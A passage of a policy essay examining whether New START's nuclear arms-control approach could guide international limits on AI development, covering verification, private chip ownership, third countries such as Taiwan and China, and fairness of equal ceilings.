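In 2023, Mauricio Baker drew a more hopeful conclusion from the history of nuclear verification. As Hatz summarises it, Baker argued that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones. Governments would have to concentrate on things they can check, such as chips, and develop the methods and institutions in advance. In 2025, Baker and several colleagues acknowledged that this preparation was far from complete. Baker can therefore accept that nobody could verify a strict AI agreement today, but disagrees with Dodge and Hochberg about whether more work would change that.

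Hatz finds that critics of nuclear comparisons usually point out that AI is software, that it changes quickly, that private companies lead its development, and that governments do not agree on the danger. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it can supply concepts, warn against past mistakes and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear rule would fail for AI is also useful. These are good reasons to study New START, but copying its rule would succeed only if AI resembled missiles in the ways that made the rule work.

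### Private owners and other countries

The two governments that signed New START owned every weapon it limited. Companies own most AI chips and often rent them to other companies, so a government would have to control its own industry to comply with an AI agreement. It might break the agreement unknowingly if a company misled it.

Other agreements have dealt with private industry. Scher and colleagues point to a 1998 law that made American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and to the two resident inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at each commercial nuclear power plant. Private ownership is no reason to rule out an AI limit, but drafters would have to look beyond New START for precedents.

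The number of countries is a harder problem. No third country had an arsenal close to the American or Russian one when New START began. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

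Two governments could still agree on the limit first and then seek help from the few places most important to making AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for these chips. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

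Their draft would cut off the supply of chips to countries that refused to cooperate and, as a last resort, allow attacks on data centres there. A treaty cannot impose duties on countries that have not joined it, so the draft bases these attacks on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. That would stretch the usual understanding of self-defence, which requires an armed attack or, on a broader reading, an imminent one.

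Countries that lag behind may also see a limit as a way to keep them behind. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Dodge and Hochberg worry instead that an AI agreement would slow the United States while China caught up.

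Either complaint could be right, depending on the numbers. A freeze at current levels would favour the leader, while an equal ceiling would require the leader to give up more. New START's negotiators could agree on equal ceilings fairly easily because, by Kristensen's 2010 estimates, the two arsenals were within about 100 warheads of each other under the treaty's counting rules.
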